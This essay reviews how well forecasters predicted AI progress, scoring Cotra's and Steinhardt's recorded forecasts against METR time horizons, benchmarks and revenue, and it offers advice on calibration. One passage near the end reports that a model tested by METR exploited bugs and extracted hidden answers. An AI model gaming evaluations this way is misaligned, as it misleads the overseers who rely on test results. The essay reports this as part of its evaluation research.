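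METR started a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now saved the returning programmers 18% of their time and the new ones 4%. The margins of error on both estimates include a small slowdown. The true savings are probably larger, because the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI were often missing from the study. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some programmers from taking part.

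Other estimates for 2026 are higher and less reliable. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On questions about the value of the work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

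### Where the two sides part

The forecasting errors may not be independent of one another. Scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are correlated across models with scores on the coding benchmarks, and Epoch AI suggests that all of them may partly measure one general capability. If so, one unexpectedly good model makes forecasts for all these benchmarks wrong at once. The timing of a release can also change the direction of the error, as it did for MATH in Steinhardt's contest. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 and about 10% above it afterward.

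If we count surprises instead of questions, there are perhaps three: the language models of 2022, the reasoning models of late 2024 and the mathematics of 2026. Even this count is skewed, because people remember breakthroughs more readily than disappointing years. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen a reasonable case that models would reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Time horizons grew faster than before, doubling about every 135 days compared with a historical 210, but there was no very large jump. A single shared shock can't explain all the errors, though, because LEAP's experts had seen the first two surprises and still expected far too little progress on FrontierMath.

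The choice of questions also matters. Researchers design benchmarks around things that models can't do yet, and AI companies then train their models to do them, so a list of benchmarks will contain a lot of fast progress. The Metaculus results fit this explanation well, but SWE-bench Verified fits poorly, since companies competed hard on that benchmark and forecasters still overestimated progress on it. Revenue is an even bigger problem for this argument, because it isn't a benchmark and was one of the largest underestimates of 2025.

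Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, have disagreed more about what benchmark scores mean than about how fast they will rise, and Erdil has argued that human-level AI is decades away. By the end of 2025 the best RE-Bench score was above the human baseline, but the tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research in a codebase of millions of lines. METR's first trial supports Erdil, since the models of early 2025 did well on coding tests but slowed experienced programmers down. The evidence from 2026 favours Lifland. If Anthropic's research really is moving twice as fast, the progress on benchmarks did lead to faster work in practice, about a year later.

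Finally, the answer depends on whose forecasts count. Company leaders came closest in Todd's comparison, and the AI Digest's respondents did not consistently overestimate or underestimate progress on benchmarks. Respondents to that survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than those who expected them later. They scored slightly worse, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Expertise in AI didn't help in METR's trial either, where machine-learning experts missed by 57 percentage points and economists by 58.

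In the XPT, experts beat superforecasters on AI, but they also expected more than superforecasters did from hydrogen and carbon capture, and were less accurate there as a result. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore come from optimism about their own field, which happened to be right in this case. The AI Digest's respondents were also forecasting one year ahead, while the XPT's participants were forecasting the Olympiad result almost three years ahead, which may explain some of the gap between the two groups.

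## Why forecasts missed, and what Cotra's own record shows

Cotra called for recorded forecasts on the assumption that people predict better after writing down their numbers and checking them later. Steinhardt, Todd and Cotra have all now done this. It clearly helped them find their mistakes, but there is much less evidence that it made their next forecasts more accurate. Cotra overestimated AI on most benchmarks for 2025, then underestimated it for 2026.

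### Steinhardt's second round

After the contest's poor first year, Steinhardt wrote down his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU on 17 July 2022, with his reasons. His review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), compares them with the best scores at the end of June 2023, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU.

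He also ranked the groups that had forecast the same benchmarks. The Metaculus crowd came first, just ahead of Steinhardt himself, followed by the XPT's experts, the XPT's superforecasters and the Hypermind forecasters. The ranking is based on only two benchmarks, which is very little evidence. The XPT also hadn't asked about 2023, so Steinhardt judged its participants against Metaculus' August 2023 forecast for 2024 instead of actual results. He used that forecast to calculate the probability of a score above each group's 95th percentile, which should be about 5% if the group's forecast was good.

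| Forecast for 2024 | Chance of a higher MATH score than the 95th percentile | Same for MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | no figure |

This favours whoever agrees with Metaculus, though the XPT's later results on both benchmarks put the two groups in the same order.

The Hypermind forecasters came last because of MMLU, where the result was far outside their range. They could enter forecasts until 14 August 2022, weeks after the first year's results. In July, Steinhardt had publicly called their median of 72.5% too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. This feedback didn't help much. One reader wondered whether some of the forecasts were left over from 2021, which would mean the problem was partly that people never updated them.

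Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts. For MATH, he had listed possible sources of improvement and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was 18 points by his count, and most of it came from sources on his list. But he had forgotten that companies would train larger models on more data, which he thought added about 2 points. He also hadn't considered that a new model could be worse in some respects. OpenAI fine-tuned its record-setting model on far less mathematical text than Google had used for Minerva, and he estimated that this lowered the score by a point.

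These figures are guesses, because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-4. Still, if Steinhardt had looked only at the score, he would have thought his MATH forecast was fine and never noticed the omission.

His improvement is weak evidence that keeping records makes forecasts better. He hadn't registered forecasts of his own in 2021, so there is no earlier score to compare with. By July 2022 he had also seen Minerva, and he was forecasting only one year ahead.

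### Cotra's forecasts for 2025

The forecasts Cotra registered in the AI Digest's survey on 13 December 2024 were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 sharply raised the best score about a week later. Cotra predicted combined revenue of $17 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the result was about $30.5 billion. According to Epoch AI, Cotra still came third out of 421 entrants. The large miss on revenue had little effect on Cotra's ranking because the median entrant predicted even less.

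Cotra first blamed a misreading of the question, which asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve. Cotra had taken it to mean revenue for the whole year, which did come to about $17 billion. But Cotra then realised that the misreading hadn't affected the forecast, which came from multiplying the survey's outdated starting figure by a bit less than four. Applying the same multiple to the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $23–24 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains about half of the error, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest.

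Some of the people behind *AI 2027* did well in the same survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) lists staff members in 10th, 16th and 41st place. They did worst, relative to other entrants, on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they too expected faster progress than happened. The group found registering its forecasts useful enough to do it again for 2026.

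### Four trends and a median of 24 hours

On 14 January, Cotra published forecasts for 2026. The one Cotra has since examined most closely was for METR's time horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours with a 50% success rate. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it reaches 5 × 2^(12/*d*) hours after a year, and the result depends heavily on which past period is used to estimate *d*.

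| Trend | Doubling time | Time horizon after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Cotra's rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained in March that she had taken the long-run trend and raised it a little in case the recent speed-up was real. Her forecast implies a doubling every 5.3 months, which doesn't match the rate in any of these periods. It is close to the midpoint between the long-run trend and the trend since 2024, which is about 26 hours when measured in doublings.

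The top of the range was a bigger problem than the median. Cotra's 80th percentile was 40 hours, so Cotra gave less than a 20% chance to the trend since 2024 continuing, despite taking that trend seriously. The footnotes to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* identify another mistake: the calculation should have covered 13 months instead of 12, because Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Over 13 months, the 7-month, 118-day and 3.5-month trends give about 18, 53 and 68 hours.

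Cotra, who had joined METR by then, revised the forecast because of Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours in February, then fixed a modelling bug in early March and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, half of Cotra's median forecast for the year. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the longest tasks. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once in six attempts and four every time. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

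Cotra also doubted that very long tasks are hard in the same way as short ones. A team can split up a software project that takes months, but several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug. AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects if some assigned work to others. Cotra didn't expect this to work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

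The March guess now looks too high. METR's latest results were published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If that refers to the usual 50% success rate, the time horizon is around 40 hours, which is well above Cotra's January median and close to her 80th percentile. At the same rate, reaching 100 hours would take nearly five more months.

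Cotra's new starting point may have been too high. Ten months at one doubling every 3.5 months multiplies the time horizon by about seven. That gives 87 hours when starting from 12 hours, but 38 hours when starting from the bottom of METR's interval. The comparison is loose because METR has since added much longer tasks, and Cotra's guess was about the kind of task in the old set.

### Scoring the January list

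| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Median | 20th to 80th percentile | Latest result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest 50% time horizon | 24 hours | 15 to 40 hours | About a work week |
| ECI | 169 | Not given | 174 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | $100 billion by July without xAI |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 1% to 7% | Open |
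| Net favourability of AI | +4 points | −10 to +8 points | Open |

Cotra forecast the ECI, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, by adding a year's growth at the recent rate of 15.5 points to the record of 154. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, about four months of growth above the forecast. However, Epoch AI can add benchmarks to the index, and a miss of five points is small enough that a change in the scale could account for some of it. Cotra's matching forecast of about 80% for FrontierMath's original tiers was also too low, since the best score was 94% by September.

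The revenue question can't be settled until the December figures arrive, but the median will almost certainly be too low again. Cotra described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, in line with the best guess for 2025's growth, but it is only 3.6 times the 2025 figure. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion, so part of this miss may be an arithmetic error.

Cotra also listed five tasks that AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five that it probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each. One of the unlikely tasks was to write, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize Problem and, according to Todd, hundreds of other important open problems, so the prediction failed unless "from scratch" includes choosing the research question, which Cotra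 didn't specify. Cotra expected about one error in each list, so a single miss doesn't indicate overconfidence, but AI far exceeded the threshold.

Several of the other tasks, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests or making a short film good enough for a festival, remain open until 31 December. For some of them, Cotra planned to rely on the judgement of friends who know current AI well.

Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated in 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. This very probably won't happen. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

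A "no" wouldn't show that 10% was too high, because events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times in ten. Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check that estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

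### Four causes, and what happens if you overcorrect

Forecasters often stay too close to the current score. A participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT commented on Steinhardt's review that Hypermind displayed the current values, which probably led poorly informed forecasters to give lower forecasts. Epoch AI found a related problem in explanations from a few dozen of the AI Digest's respondents. On Cybench, the benchmark they underestimated most, many argued that the tasks were hard without extrapolating the existing trend.

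Forecasters can correct for this by checking the baseline's date and then starting from the past year's rate of change. This method can overshoot if the latest score was an unusual jump or the scale has a limit. Some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest average anyone could achieve.

A second cause is averaging an old trend with a new one. Todd did this in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Cotra's 24-hour forecast looks like a similar average. It's better to give each trend a probability and keep both in the forecast. If Cotra had put even odds on the 7-month trend and the 118-day trend, at least a quarter of her forecast would have been above 43 hours, because about half of the outcomes under the faster trend are above that. Her 80th percentile would then have been well above 40 hours.

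Cotra suggested using only the previous year's trend. That would have worked better in January, but a single year contains few record-setting models, so one lucky measurement can change the slope a lot. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 alone, compared with 135 days in early 2025. *METR time horizons* gives reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies can't keep raising the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). No slowdown was visible by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year.

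Forecasts based on long periods of data have missed elsewhere too. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict the length of tasks that models could do without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was seven minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that this model can probably already do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes.

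The shape of the curve also matters, because even when ability improves steadily, benchmark scores tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Todd had underrated how much a rise from 2% to 4% meant, and now treats it as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%. On a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, the improvement that takes a model from 2% to 4% also takes it from 10% to about 18%, from 50% to 67%, and from 90% to 95%. Treating doublings as equivalent is roughly right only for low scores, and the error becomes large for high ones.

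Reasoning from the S-curve contributed to the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents argued that scores approach the maximum quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, and predicted around 90%, but no model reached that score. Epoch AI found that the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems. The S-curve is itself an assumption. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so no transformation of the scores can guarantee a straight line.

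Time horizons have the same problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easy stretch will make later progress look easier than it is.

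Finally, many intervals are too narrow. Steinhardt thought his forecast for 2024 looked better than the XPT experts' mainly because he had practised calibration. Their medians on MATH were almost identical, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. He also recommends leaving some probability for "other" causes, since his own list had missed one. But the AI Digest's respondents already had about the right share of results inside their 80% intervals, so wider ones would have made their forecasts less informative without improving their calibration.

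All four remedies are for forecasts of measured abilities, and using them to forecast practical work could produce estimates that are far too high. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon to 26.7 hours for September 2026. OpenAI's estimate from its own internal work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The two figures cover very different tasks, and the first was estimated from ECI scores, not measured, so the true gap may be much smaller. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on real tasks.

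### What to write down

Cotra's time-horizon forecast was more careful than most, and it still left out several things that would have made it easier to check.

| Part of the record | What Cotra wrote in January | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 14 January 2026 | Nothing |
| Baseline | 4 hours 49 minutes, for Opus 4.5 | The model's release date |
| Resolution rule | Longest 50% time horizon reported by 31 December | What to do if METR changed its tasks |
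| Distribution | 15, 24 and 40 hours at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles | The top fifth of the range |
| Reasons | Almost none for the median | The doubling times, which Cotra worked out in March |
| Review date | End of the year | An earlier check |

The resolution rule needs the most care because METR's numbers depend on its methods. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Many of the times people need to complete the tasks are also estimates. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

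Cheating by models also makes forecasts harder to score. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs and extracted hidden answers more often than any public model METR had tested in that setup. Its time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. Forecasters should say in advance which figure counts, and someone with no stake in the result should decide close cases. Lifland, who settled the questions and chose the scoring method for the AI Digest's survey, stayed anonymous on its leaderboard.

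A full distribution shows how surprised the forecaster should be. Two forecasters could give the same 20th and 80th percentiles even if one gave 100 hours a 15% chance and the other gave it 1%. The reasons should include the calculation, so that a reviewer can tell whether the trend or the starting date was wrong. For AI, the first review should come after the next major model or within about three months, whichever is sooner. The original forecast should stay beside any revision, as Cotra's did, so that both can be scored.
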